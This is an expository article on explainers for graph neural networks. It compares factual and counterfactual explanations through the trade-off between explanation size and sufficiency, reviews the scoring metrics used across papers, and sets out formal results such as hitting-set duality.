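# Factual and Counterfactual Explanations: The Trade-off Between Explanation Size and Sufficiency

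## Two kinds of explanation and why their size matters

Many machine-learning models return a prediction without a reason. An explainer supplies one afterwards by picking out the parts of a particular input that led the trained model to its prediction. There are two main kinds of explanation. A factual explanation is a part of the input that, on its own, yields the same prediction as the whole input. A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input, as small as possible, that makes the model predict something else. Size matters for both because a person has to read the explanation. But the smaller the explanation, the harder it is to ensure that a factual one keeps the prediction or a counterfactual one changes it.

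Researchers have worked out this trade-off in most detail for graph neural networks (GNNs). A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations or atoms joined by chemical bonds. A GNN takes a graph and predicts a label for a single node, such as the topic of one paper, or for the whole graph.

### From a molecule to an edge mask

A common test case is a molecule that a GNN predicts to be mutagenic, meaning liable to cause mutations. Laboratories check this with the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to the chemical and counts the mutated colonies. In *Bacterial mutagenicity test data*, Hakura, Awogi and colleagues (2021) call a chemical positive if the count is at least double that of an untreated control, rises with the dose, and does so again when the test is repeated. *GNNX-BENCH*, a benchmark of GNN explainers by Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023),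 uses a dataset called Mutagenicity, which labels 4,337 compounds as mutagenic or not. The average compound has about 30 atoms (nodes) and 31 bonds (edges).

The model receives a table of which atoms bond with which, and a short list of features for each atom, such as its element. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break down what happens next into three steps:

1. For each pair of neighbouring nodes, the GNN computes a "message" from the current numerical descriptions of the two nodes and the relation between them.
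2. Each node gathers the messages from its neighbours into one.
3. The GNN combines that gathered message with the node's old description to produce a new one.

One pass through these steps is a layer. After three layers, an atom's description carries information from every atom up to three bonds away. The model then pools the descriptions of all the atoms, for instance by averaging them, computes a probability for each class, and predicts the more probable one. The standard GNN in Kosan and colleagues' benchmark classifies about 87% of unseen Mutagenicity compounds correctly.

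The reason for a prediction can't be read directly off the model because, by the last layer, the description of one nitrogen atom mixes in information from everything around it. Ying and colleagues left the trained model unchanged and learned an edge mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each edge. Multiplying the edges by the mask weakens the messages that cross low-scoring bonds. The explainer adjusts the numbers step by step to keep the original prediction probable, while a penalty equal to the sum of the mask pushes most of them down. It then discards the low-scoring edges, and the remaining edges form the explanation. The method uses fractional numbers because a molecule with 31 bonds has more than two billion possible subsets of bonds, far too many to try one by one for every molecule.

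### The two definitions

Write $G$ for the input graph and $\Phi(G)$ for the model's prediction on it. Kosan and colleagues define the factual problem as a search for the smallest subgraph $G_S$ with the same prediction:

$$G_S = \arg\min_{G' \subseteq G,\ \Phi(G') = \Phi(G)} \lVert A(G') \rVert$$

Here $A(G')$ is the table of connections in the candidate subgraph, and the bars stand for the sum of its entries, which amounts to counting edges. The counterfactual problem is a search for the nearest graph $G^*$ with a different prediction:

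$$G^* = \arg\min_{G' \in \mathbb{G},\ \Phi(G') \neq \Phi(G)} \mathrm{dist}(G, G')$$

The set $\mathbb{G}$ contains every graph one can make by altering $G$, and the distance is usually the number of edge edits, with the nodes unchanged. Early counterfactual explainers could only delete edges, while several newer ones also add them. The definitions have otherwise changed little, and *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) uses nearly the same pair, adding only that the altered graph should remain plausible.

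Both formulas minimise size subject to a condition on the prediction. If explainers solved these problems exactly, they would all meet the condition and tie on size, leaving nothing to compare. In practice explainers approximate, so their output can be larger than necessary or fail to meet the condition. A comparison therefore needs two numbers, one for each kind of error.

### The nitrobenzene example

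Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, use a single molecule to illustrate what each kind of search tends to get wrong. A model predicts that the molecule is mutagenic, and the accepted reason is that it contains a nitrobenzene structure, a ring of six carbon atoms carrying a nitro group (NO₂).

The factual search finds the nitrobenzene, but it also picks up surplus edges from other carbon rings. The model still predicts "mutagenic" with those edges included, so the factual condition doesn't exclude them. Only the preference for small explanations could exclude them, and here it was too weak. The counterfactual search returns three edges. Deleting them breaks the nitrobenzene and changes the prediction to "non-mutagenic". But the full structure has nine bonds even without its hydrogens, and a chemist who saw only those three would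 not learn what made the molecule suspect.

Under the factual definition, the surplus ring edges are a mistake unless the model relies on them. The three edges are not a mistake. Removing part of a structure can be enough to change the prediction, so a search for the smallest change should not be expected to return the whole structure. The result becomes misleading when someone reads a minimal change as a full account of the cause. Tan and colleagues' method, CF², looks for sets of edges that pass both the factual and the counterfactual test.

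The phrase "accepted reason" is also imprecise, because the nitrobenzene structure and mutagenicity don't always occur together. Tan and colleagues count 531 molecules with the structure among the 4,337, and 448 of those are mutagenic. Another 1,953 mutagenic molecules do not contain it. To have a known right answer, they kept only the 2,301 molecules that either have the structure and are mutagenic or lack it and are not. Hakura and colleagues call a nitro group on an aromatic ring a representative warning sign for mutagenicity, but nitrobenzene by itself is not mutagenic, and neither were five of the nine nitrobenzene compounds in their collection.

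The example still holds despite this, because an explanation of a GNN is a claim about the GNN. In *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values*, Roth (2026) tested whether a model relies on nitro groups, using a GNN trained on Ames results for about 6,500 compounds. Roth cut each molecule into fragments and measured how much each fragment changed the model's output, on average, across all combinations of the other fragments. Aromatic nitro groups were among the fragments that shifted the output most towards "mutagenic".

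Roth then ran a chemist's version of a counterfactual test by swapping fragments of a molecule that the model gave a 94% probability of being mutagenic. When Roth replaced a plain carbon ring with various other groups, the model still classed 81% of the resulting compounds as mutagenic. When Roth instead replaced a nitrogen-bearing fragment that had a much higher score, the model classed 92% as non-mutagenic. Each swap replaced a single fragment, but only the second was close to a counterfactual explanation. Roth warns that these results describe the model's predictions and do not measure toxicity.

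### Why neither number means anything alone

Explanation size is paired with sufficiency, the share of inputs whose prediction stays the same when the model runs on the explainer's output graph. Sufficiency should be high for a factual explainer, which outputs the part of the graph it kept, and low for a counterfactual explainer, which outputs an edited graph. Many papers instead report the flip rate, which is one minus the sufficiency.

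An explainer can easily get a perfect score on size or sufficiency by ignoring the other. A factual explainer that always returned the whole graph would have a sufficiency of 1, because the model would receive the same input twice, but Tan and colleagues point out that such a "subgraph" conveys nothing. An explainer that always returned a single edge would keep its explanations small, but in a molecule, two atoms and a bond may preserve nothing of what the model's prediction depended on.

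A counterfactual explainer can succeed trivially by rewriting the input. With enough edits, it can replace the molecule with another that the model already classifies as non-mutagenic. Villia, Gouidis and colleagues (2026), in *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, observe that an explainer is more likely to flip the prediction the more edits it makes. In one of their experiments, a model classifies molecules, which have about 25 bonds each on average, by whether they can enter the brain. One explainer, GCFExplainer, flipped the prediction for every molecule, but it made nearly 17 edits on average, so many that it is hard to call the result an explanation of the original molecule.

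A small average size can mislead just as badly. *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, He and Li, 2026) compared seven methods on the molecular dataset MUTAG, scoring each by its flip rate and by the distance between the original and altered graphs. InduCE had the smallest distance, 5.6, but flipped the prediction for fewer than 1% of molecules. These averages usually cover only the inputs on which the explainer succeeded, so a method that succeeds on only a few easy cases can seem to produce small explanations in general.

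### Comparing on both at once

Developers need to know whether a new explainer is better than the old ones or only trades size for sufficiency. Anyone choosing or auditing an explainer also needs to know what its users give up.

The usual tool for this is dominance. One explainer dominates another if it is at least as good on both size and sufficiency and better on one of them. An explainer is Pareto-optimal if no other explainer in the comparison dominates it. Here are four invented factual explainers, tested on molecules with 31 bonds:

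| Explainer | Edges kept, on average | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.70 |
| B | 10 | 0.90 |
| C | 12 | 0.85 |
| D | 31 | 1.00 |

B dominates C because it keeps fewer edges and preserves more predictions, so there is no reason to use C, however the two measures are weighted. Neither A nor B dominates the other. A is half the size, B preserves more predictions, and the choice depends on whether the reader can accept five more edges. D returns the whole molecule, but it is also Pareto-optimal because none of the others reaches a sufficiency of 1. Dominance rules out explainers that are worse for every purpose, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily good.

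The same thing happens in real comparisons. On MUTAG, Zheng and colleagues' method flipped 99.8% of predictions at a distance of 14.2. It dominates a version of GNNExplainer adapted to produce counterfactuals, which flipped 87.6% at a distance of 18.0. But InduCE, which fails on more than 99% of molecules, is still Pareto-optimal because no other method in the comparison has a smaller distance.

The best explainer can also depend on the dataset. Kosan and colleagues used size and sufficiency to look for Pareto-optimal explainers across many datasets and found no factual explainer that performed best on all of them.

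Such comparisons only make sense within one kind of explanation. *RACE* (2026) presents a counterfactual explainer for graphs with several types of node and edge, and plots each method's flip rate against the cost of its deletions. The new explainer dominates CF², the strongest competing method, on all three datasets. Factual explainers such as GNNExplainer, in their original form, have flip rates near zero in the same experiments because they are designed to preserve the prediction, so the paper rightly does not count that result as a win.

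## Scoring an explanation: prediction kept or flipped, and size

Comparing explainers on size and sufficiency requires knowing what each score measures. Papers on GNN explainers use many names for closely related scores, and a good counterfactual explainer has a high "fidelity" in one paper and a low one in another. Knowing which graph the model received as input clears up most of the confusion.

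### One formula, two graphs

Kosan and colleagues compute sufficiency over $n$ input graphs as

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big(\Phi(G_S^i) = \Phi(G^i)\big)$$

Here $G^i$ is the $i$-th input graph and $G_S^i$ is the explainer's output graph for that input. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they don't, so the formula gives the share of matches. Computing this share requires one model run per explanation, while some later measures average over many perturbed versions.

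The benchmark applies this formula to both kinds of explainer. The best possible score is 1 for a factual explainer, whose $G_S$ is the kept subgraph, and 0 for a counterfactual one, whose $G_S$ is the edited graph.

In its counterfactual setting, RCExplainer looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction. It has a sufficiency of 0.91 on AIDS, a dataset of 2,000 molecules labelled by whether they are active against HIV. This means that 91% of the molecules kept their original prediction and only 9% flipped, about 18 of the 200 reserved for testing. The same 0.91 would be an excellent factual score. On Mutagenicity, RCExplainer scored 0.40, so it flipped 60% of the compounds, deleting about one bond from each. Quoting the flip rate (0.09 and 0.60) keeps readers from mistaking a high counterfactual sufficiency for a good result.

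The formula compares the model's output with its earlier output and ignores the true label. If the GNN wrongly calls a harmless molecule mutagenic, a factual explanation that preserves the mistake counts as a success, because the explanation is meant to account for that mistake. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022), an evaluation framework for GNN explainers, also offers a version that uses the true label. It records a failure when the model is right on the whole graph and wrong on the explanation, or the other way round. With two classes, the versions always agree, because any change of prediction also changes whether the model is right. With three or more classes, they differ whenever the prediction changes from one wrong class to another.

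### Necessity, PS, PN and fidelity

A subgraph can preserve the prediction without being the only thing that supports it. Suppose a model calls a molecule mutagenic if it has at least one nitro group, and the molecule has two. Either group alone keeps the prediction, but removing either one changes nothing, because the other is still there. To detect this, Kosan and colleagues also run the model on the residual graph $R^i$, which is what remains of $G^i$ after removing the explanation:

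$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big(\Phi(R^i) \neq \Phi(G^i)\big)$$

Tan and colleagues use the same two quantities but call them by names from causal inference, the probability of sufficiency (PS) and the probability of necessity (PN). Despite the names, both are just fractions of the test inputs, and higher is better. Tan and colleagues, like Amara and colleagues, also combine the two into one score.

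When a counterfactual explainer only deletes edges, the edited graph is the residual graph of the deleted edges, so PN equals the flip rate. PS, however, differs from the sufficiency in Kosan and colleagues' counterfactual results. Tan and colleagues tested CF-GNNExplainer, which searches for a small set of edges to delete, on the citation network CiteSeer. It picked 2.6 edges per paper on average. Deleting them changed 69.5% of the predictions, while keeping only them preserved 82%, so PS is 0.82, where high is good. Under Kosan and colleagues' convention, the same explanations would have a sufficiency of 0.305, the share of predictions left unchanged by the deletions, where low is good. An explainer that also adds edges has no residual graph in this sense, because edges that were not in the input cannot be removed from it.

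Another widely used pair comes from Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a survey of explainers. Fidelity+ measures what happens when the explanation is missing, and Fidelity− what happens when only the explanation is left. Each has a label form and a probability form. Write $p_i(\cdot)$ for the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted for input $i$. The probability forms are

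$$\text{Fidelity+} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p_i(G^i) - p_i(R^i)\big), \qquad \text{Fidelity−} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p_i(G^i) - p_i(G_S^i)\big)$$

Removing a good explanation from the input lowers the model's confidence a lot (high Fidelity+), while keeping only the explanation lowers it little (low Fidelity−). Research on text classifiers calls a drop in probability like Fidelity− "sufficiency", so lower sufficiency is better there. In the label forms, which use matches and mismatches between predicted labels instead of probabilities, Fidelity+ equals necessity and Fidelity− equals one minus sufficiency.

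| Measure | Graph the model receives | What it reports | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of a factual explainer, PS | Kept subgraph | Share of predictions unchanged | High |
| Fidelity−, label form | Kept subgraph | Share of predictions changed | Low |
| Fidelity−, probability form | Kept subgraph | Average fall in probability | Low |
| Necessity, PN, Fidelity+ in label form | Residual graph | Share of predictions changed | High |
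| Fidelity+, probability form | Residual graph | Average fall in probability | High |
| Sufficiency of a counterfactual explainer | Edited graph | Share of predictions unchanged | Low |
| Flip rate | Edited graph | Share of predictions changed | High |

The word "fidelity" on its own could refer to several of these rows. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), which evaluates CF-GNNExplainer, defines fidelity as the share of predictions that stay the same after the edits, so lower is better. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced RCExplainer, defines it as the fall in probability after removing the explanation, so higher is better. "Validity" is also ambiguous, since many papers on counterfactuals use it for the flip rate, but *Zorro* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a factual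 explanation that preserves the prediction.

Funke and colleagues also point out that using the entire input as its own explanation gets the top Fidelity+ score, because removing it leaves the model nothing to base its prediction on. This holds only if the model predicts a different class for an empty input. A model that classifies a molecule as non-mutagenic unless it detects a suspicious feature will keep that classification however much of the molecule one removes. Bajaj and colleagues compute fidelity only for inputs with the positive label, such as mutagenic compounds, so their scores aren't comparable with scores that cover both classes.

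### Counting labels or measuring probabilities

Suppose a two-class model gives a molecule a 0.99 probability of being mutagenic. Reducing the input to one explanation lowers that probability to 0.51, and reducing it to another lowers it to 0.49. Under sufficiency, the first is a complete success and the second a complete failure, although they differ by two percentage points. The first also scores the same as an explanation that keeps the probability at 0.99. Yuan and colleagues describe the probability forms as more sensitive for this reason.

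A fall in probability doesn't show whether the prediction flipped. If edits lower the predicted probability for one molecule from 0.99 to 0.69 and for another from 0.55 to 0.45, the first fall is three times as large, but only the second produces a counterfactual. An average is even less informative, since an average fall of 0.3 could mean that every probability fell by 0.3 and no prediction flipped, or that a third of the probabilities fell by 0.9, flipping those predictions, while the rest stayed the same.

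The sign of Fidelity− causes problems too. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on Graph-Twitter, a set of tweets turned into graphs of words, the explainer SubgraphX scored about −0.11 when it kept 30% of each graph. On average, the model was about 11 percentage points more confident in its prediction when given the fragment than when given the whole tweet. Because lower scores count as better, this beats a score of 0, even though an explanation that raises the model's confidence hasn't reproduced its behaviour exactly. Positive and negative differences can also cancel out in the average. Amara and colleagues avoid both problems by taking the absolute value of each difference when they explain the model's own predictions.

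For classifiers, Amara and colleagues prefer to count how often the predicted label is kept or flipped, and they consider probabilities better suited to models that predict a quantity. Labels seem the right basis for classifiers because both definitions of an explanation refer to the predicted class. Probabilities are also worth reporting because they can show what kind of inputs an explainer flipped. In Villia and colleagues' comparative study, the explainer RSGG-CE flipped 34% of the molecules in BBBP, the dataset on entry into the brain, and the original class's probability fell by only 0.12 on average for the flipped molecules. With two classes, the original class's probability must be below 0.5 after a flip. The average before the edits must therefore have been below 0.62, so RSGG-CE succeeded mostly on molecules about which the model was already uncertain.

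### What counts towards size

The size of a factual explanation is the number of edges it keeps, and the size of a counterfactual one is the number of edits it makes, with each deletion or addition counting as one. Even edge counts can be ambiguous, because a connection table lists an undirected edge twice, once from each end, and not everyone halves the total. Kosan and colleagues list 4,100 edges for BA-Shapes, an artificial graph with 700 nodes, while Villia and colleagues list 2,055, most likely because the larger count includes both directions. But Kosan and colleagues' figure for Mutagenicity clearly counts each bond once, so the convention can change between datasets in the same paper.

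Node features complicate the count further. A paper in CiteSeer has 3,703 features, and Tan and colleagues' formula for an explanation's complexity adds the number of features kept to the number of edges kept. They sensibly tested the two in separate experiments, where their method, CF², kept about 3 edges per paper in one and about 63 features in the other. If they had reported only the total of 66, readers could have learned almost nothing about the edges.

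Most factual explainers don't output a set of edges in the first place. They output a soft mask, meaning an edge mask with fractional values. If the model receives this mask directly, every edge is still present at some strength, and the explanation has no definite size. Turning the mask into a set requires a rule, and there are three common ones:

- **Threshold:** keep every edge that scores above a fixed value. Tan and colleagues use 0.5.
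- **Sparsity:** keep a fixed fraction of the edges in each graph.
- **Top k:** sort the edges by score and keep the k highest.

The explanation a threshold selects depends on how the explainer scales its scores. Suppose two explainers rank the 31 bonds of a molecule in the same order, but one scores them from 0.55 to 0.9 and the other from 0.05 to 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all the bonds for the first explainer and none for the second. Top-k selection uses only the order, so it would return the same explanation for both.

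Sparsity measures an explanation's size relative to the input. The usual formula, in Yuan and colleagues' survey and elsewhere, is $1 - m/M$, where $m$ is the number of edges in the explanation and $M$ the number in the graph, so a high value means a small explanation. Papers often reverse this relationship in their descriptions. Yuan and colleagues describe sparsity as the fraction of features selected, but their formula subtracts that fraction from 1. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* calls it the proportion of edges removed, but adds that 0 means all of them were removed. Bajaj and colleagues invert the fraction in the formula, which would give an explanation with 5 of 30 edges a sparsity of −5. Checking a paper's numbers against an example is safer than trusting its definition.

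Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing explainers at equal sparsity. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey*, object that the same sparsity can affect different inputs very differently. Dropping half the edges may not change the prediction for a node with a large neighbourhood, but it can for a node with a small one. The same sparsity can also leave some explanations too large for a reader to take in. At a sparsity of 0.7, the explanation of a molecule with 31 bonds keeps about 9 of them. In DD, a dataset of proteins in Kosan and colleagues' benchmark, the average graph has about 716 edges, and the same sparsity leaves about 215.

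Amara and colleagues chose top-k selection because it is the only one of the three rules that caps the number of edges regardless of the graph and the explainer. Kosan and colleagues also use it. It suits a size score, which is meant to measure how much a person has to read, but it has drawbacks. An explainer restricted to five edges can't return all nine bonds of nitrobenzene, and one that must return fifteen has to add at least six others. If a graph has no more than k edges, the explainer returns all of it and automatically keeps the prediction. The molecules in MUTAG have about 20 bonds on average, so with a k of 20, many explanations would keep the prediction only because they contain the whole molecule.

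Some methods also don't rank edges directly, so their output has to be converted. SubgraphX, for example, returns whole subgraphs with a score for each. To rank the edges, Kosan and colleagues took its 20 best subgraphs, gave each edge one point for every subgraph that contained it, and rescaled the totals. This makes the comparison possible, but the explanations compared are not exactly the ones SubgraphX would have returned.

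Letting each method set its own explanation size also affects the comparison. On their selected set of mutagenicity molecules, Tan and colleagues fixed GNNExplainer at 15 edges and let CF-GNNExplainer set its own size, which averaged 7.7 edges. The PS was 97% for GNNExplainer and 7% for CF-GNNExplainer. Part of that gap arises because CF-GNNExplainer isn't designed to preserve the prediction, but its explanations also had about half as many edges.

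### Ten kept edges are not ten edits

Factual and counterfactual explanations of the same size can give the model very different amounts of the graph, so plotting both against size on one chart can be misleading. For a molecule with 31 bonds, a factual explanation of size 10 gives the model 10 bonds. A counterfactual explanation of size 10 makes 10 edits, so the model receives 21 bonds if all the edits are deletions, 31 if half are additions, and 41 if all are additions.

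A factual explanation that keeps all 31 bonds is certain to preserve the prediction, while a counterfactual explanation with no edits can't flip it. The maximum sizes also differ. A factual explanation can have at most 31 edges, but a counterfactual one can have up to 435 edits, because an explainer can add or delete an edge between any two of the 30 atoms. In Kosan and colleagues' benchmark, CLEAR, an explainer that generates new graphs, made about 165 edits per success on the AIDS dataset, where the average molecule has only 16 bonds.

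Sparsity isn't comparable between factual and counterfactual explainers either. A sparsity of 0.9 means that a factual explainer kept 10% of the edges, but that a counterfactual explainer removed 10%.

### How averaging rewards failure

If a factual explainer returns five edges that don't preserve the prediction, those edges still count towards its average explanation size. When a counterfactual explainer finds no change that flips the prediction, there is no explanation to measure. Villia and colleagues state that their average sizes cover only the inputs for which the explainer found a counterfactual. Kosan and colleagues enter "NA" for size where an explainer flipped nothing, which implies the same rule.

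A counterfactual explainer's flip rate covers all inputs, but its average size covers only the inputs it managed to flip. On Graph-Twitter, Villia and colleagues found that CF² needed 1.6 edits on average and GCFExplainer needed 18.3. But CF² flipped 1% of the tweets, while GCFExplainer flipped all of them. The averages therefore don't show how many edits GCFExplainer needed for the few tweets that CF² could flip.

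An average over so few successes is also unstable. Kosan and colleagues ran CF² on AIDS three times with different random starting points. The average size was 5.25 in one run and 6 in another, and the remaining run had no average because it flipped no predictions. Those two averages cover about four and two molecules, since the flip rates were 2% and 1% on about 200 molecules. In the paper on their own explainer, Villia and colleagues put confidence intervals on a robustness score because they had the same concern about small numbers of successes, but they did not put them on size.

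When an explainer returns several counterfactuals for one input, the evaluator must also choose which to score. Villia and colleagues use the best one for the main average and separately report the first one found. On BBBP, GCFExplainer's first counterfactual took 35 edits on average, about twice as many as its best.

An invented example shows how far the usual average can mislead. Take 100 graphs, of which 40 are easy to flip and 60 are hard, and three explainers:

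- P flips 30 of the easy graphs with 3 edits each and fails on everything else.
- Q flips all 40 easy graphs with 2 edits each and 50 of the hard ones with 9 edits each.
- R flips the same 30 easy graphs as P, but with 1 edit each.

Q makes $40 \times 2 + 50 \times 9 = 530$ edits over 90 successes, an average of 5.9, while P averages 3.0. Wherever P succeeds, Q succeeds with fewer edits. Q's average is higher only because it includes 50 hard graphs that P failed on. In a results table, though, P would look about twice as concise as Q, and neither would dominate the other, since Q has the higher flip rate. The average also doesn't describe a typical Q explanation, because each one takes either 2 edits or 9.

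### Two remedies

One way to correct this is to compare sizes only on inputs that every explainer flipped. In the example, these are 30 easy graphs, on which P needs 3 edits, Q needs 2 and R needs 1, so P loses its false advantage.

The drawback of comparing explainers only on inputs they can all explain is that the weakest one determines which inputs remain. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) had this problem with non-graph data. It compared methods that remove features from an input until the predicted class changes. On a fraud dataset, the comparison covered only inputs for which every method had found a counterfactual. One method, SHAP-C, failed on every input with more than 12 active features, so only small inputs were left. On those, removing features at random did not perform significantly worse than the purpose-built algorithms. When an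 input has only one feature, for example, any method will find it. The comparison was fair to each method, but it excluded the larger inputs, where a good algorithm could have done better than random removal.

The other remedy keeps all the inputs. Fix a budget of $k$ edits and count the share of inputs that the explainer flips within it:

$$F(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big(\Phi(G_S^i) \neq \Phi(G^i) \ \text{and}\ \mathrm{dist}(G^i, G_S^i) \leq k\big)$$

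A failure counts against the explainer at every budget, as though it had needed infinitely many edits. When $k$ is large enough, $F(k)$ equals the ordinary flip rate. Here are all the measures for the invented example:

| Measure | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Average edits, successes only | 3.0 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Average edits on the 30 graphs that all three flipped | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
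| Share flipped within 1 edit | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Share flipped within 2 edits | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Share flipped within 3 edits | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Share flipped within 9 edits | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

P never beats Q at any budget, so there is no reason to choose P. R beats Q if the reader will accept only one edit, but loses to it if the reader will accept two or more. The shared-inputs comparison would have missed this trade-off, because it puts R ahead of Q and leaves out the 60 graphs that Q flipped and R did not.

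Computing $F(k)$ requires the number of edits for each input, but papers usually publish only averages. Sometimes the averages are enough to compare two methods. On BBBP, Villia and colleagues report that D4Explainer, which generates edited graphs with a diffusion model, flipped 90% of the molecules with an average of 10.49 edits, while CF² flipped 22% with an average of 2.05. Every flip takes at least one edit, so D4Explainer's flips used an average of 9.49 edits beyond the first. Flips that took more than 13 edits used at least 13 beyond the first, so they make up at most 9.49/13, or 73%, of its flips. At least 27% of its flips therefore took 13 edits or fewer, which is at least 24% of all the molecules. CF² flipped only 22% with any number of edits, so D4Explainer flipped more molecules at every limit of 13 edits or more. For smaller limits, the published averages don't show which method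 flipped more.

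## How small a sufficient or a prediction-flipping set can be

D4Explainer made an average of about ten edits per flipped prediction on BBBP. That average doesn't show whether a better explainer could have flipped the same predictions with two edits, because a model may keep its prediction after every possible pair of edits. Each model sets a lower limit on the size of its explanations. For simple models, one can compute this limit exactly, and a large explanation is sometimes the smallest possible.

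### Fixing a prediction and changing it

The strictest definitions come from formal explainability, a field that treats a model as a mathematical function and proves statements about it. An input here is a list of features, such as the answers on a loan form or the presence or absence of each bond in a molecule. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define two kinds of explanation:

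- **Abductive explanation:** a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction as long as they keep their values, whatever values the other features take.
- **Contrastive explanation:** a minimal set of features that can change the prediction when only they vary.

"Minimal" means that the set stops working if it loses any feature. Sets that meet these conditions without being minimal are called sufficient sets and flipping sets below. In symbols, for a model $f$ and an input $\mathbf{x}$:

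$$S \text{ is sufficient if } f(\mathbf{z}) = f(\mathbf{x}) \text{ for every } \mathbf{z} \text{ that agrees with } \mathbf{x} \text{ on } S$$

$$C \text{ is flipping if } f(\mathbf{z}) \neq f(\mathbf{x}) \text{ for some } \mathbf{z} \text{ that agrees with } \mathbf{x} \text{ outside } C$$

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. It predicts "read" if the item is short ($x_1$) and either starts a new thread ($x_2$) or has a known author ($x_3$). With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule is $f = x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$. The example input is $(1,1,1)$, an item with all three properties.

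Being short and starting a new thread guarantees the prediction, and so does being short and having a known author. The abductive explanations are therefore {1,2} and {1,3}. The prediction changes if the item becomes long, or if it loses both the new thread and the known author, so the contrastive explanations are {1} and {2,3}. (The paper gives {1,2} as the only abductive explanation, but {1,3} meets its definition too.)

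### Each kind determines the other

Each of the two sufficient sets shares a feature with each of the two flipping sets. This is true of every model. A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and the other way round. The argument is short:

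1. A set $S$ fails to be sufficient exactly when changing the features outside $S$ can flip the prediction, so that those outside features form a flipping set.
2. Adding features to a flipping set gives another flipping set, because the added features can simply keep their original values.
3. So $S$ fails exactly when some contrastive explanation lies entirely outside it. It is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation.

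In the example, a set that hits both {1} and {2,3} must contain feature 1 and either 2 or 3, which gives {1,2} and {1,3} again.

Because of this result, known as hitting-set duality, the sets that one kind of explainer finds limit how small the other kind's sets can be. If changing a single feature flips the prediction, every sufficient set must contain that feature. Suppose that deleting any one of the nine bonds in a nitrobenzene structure makes a model predict "non-mutagenic". The smallest sufficient set then contains all nine bonds, while the smallest counterfactual deletes only one. More generally, if an explainer finds five flipping sets, no two of which share a feature, every sufficient set must have at least five features.

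*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that, by the same duality, a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. No feature therefore matters only for keeping the prediction or only for changing it. The duality also offers a way to compute the smallest sufficient set, by listing the contrastive explanations and then finding their smallest hitting set. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), this is often faster than searching for the sufficient set directly.

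### The "at least k of n" rule

Suppose a model predicts the positive class when at least $k$ of its $n$ features are on, and all $n$ are on in the input.

The smallest sufficient set has $k$ features, because keeping $k$ features on guarantees the prediction, whereas if only $k-1$ are kept on, all the others might be off. Flipping the prediction requires leaving at most $k-1$ features on, so at least $n-k+1$ must be switched off.

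One can also ask for a set that passes both tests, as CF² does. Such a set needs at least $k$ features to keep the prediction on its own and at least $n-k+1$ to flip it when removed, so its smallest size is the larger of the two. With ten features:

| Features that must be on ($k$) | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest flipping set | Smallest set that passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (OR) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
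| 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 (AND) | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The extremes are OR, where any one feature is enough for the prediction, and AND, where the prediction requires all of them. The molecule with two nitro groups, either of which was enough for "mutagenic", is an OR with $n = 2$.

For a fixed $n$, if the sizes of the two kinds of explanation add up to $n+1$, making one smaller makes the other larger. No model can exceed that total. If the smallest flipping set has $c$ features, then changing any $c-1$ features doesn't change the prediction, so any set of $n-c+1$ features is sufficient. The total can be much lower. For example, a model that uses only one feature has a sufficient set and a flipping set of size 1 each.

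With $k = 3$, eight edits is therefore the fewest that can flip this model's prediction, but an explainer that keeps eight features is keeping five more than it needs. For the same reason, equally good explainers can produce explanations of different average sizes on different models or datasets.

The rule also shows that the smallest explanation need not be unique. With $n=10$ and $k=3$, any three features are sufficient, so there are 120 smallest sufficient sets. For a majority rule over the 31 bonds of an average Mutagenicity molecule, where $k=16$, there are about 300 million, so two explainers could return quite different bonds and both be right.

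### Accepting a small chance of error

An explanation that guarantees the prediction in every case can require many features. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give an invented example of an approved loan whose strict explanation lists six conditions, including the applicant's income, citizenship and time in employment. Two conditions, an income of at least 65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income, might be enough to predict approval for 98% of the applicants who meet them. Koriche and colleagues argue for the shorter version because people can usually handle only four or five interacting variables at once.

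A probabilistic sufficient reason is a set of features that preserves the prediction with at least a chosen probability $\delta$ when the remaining features vary at random. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, use binary features and give every combination of the remaining ones equal probability. Setting $\delta = 1$ gives the strict definition, in which the prediction must stay the same for every combination.

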